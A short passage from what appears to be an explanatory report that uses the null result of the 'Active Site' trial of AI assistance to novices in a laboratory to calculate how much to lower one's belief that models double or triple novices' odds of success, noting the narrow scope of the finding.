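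Active Site's trial allows a better-founded calculation, though of a narrower question. The trial had about a 64 per cent chance of finding no significant effect if models doubled novices' odds of success, and about a 95 per cent chance if they made no difference. The null result was therefore about 1.5 times as likely if models made no difference, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to 40 per cent. If the comparison is instead with a tripling of the odds, the null result was 3.5 times as likely if models made no difference, and the probability of a tripling falls from 50 to 22 per cent.

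These factors come from the trial's design and the observed success rate, so people with opposite views of AI risk can both use them. They apply only to novices using mid-2025 models in that laboratory. An expert drawing conclusions about attackers still has to estimate how much more time, money or skill they would have, and the trial varied none of those.
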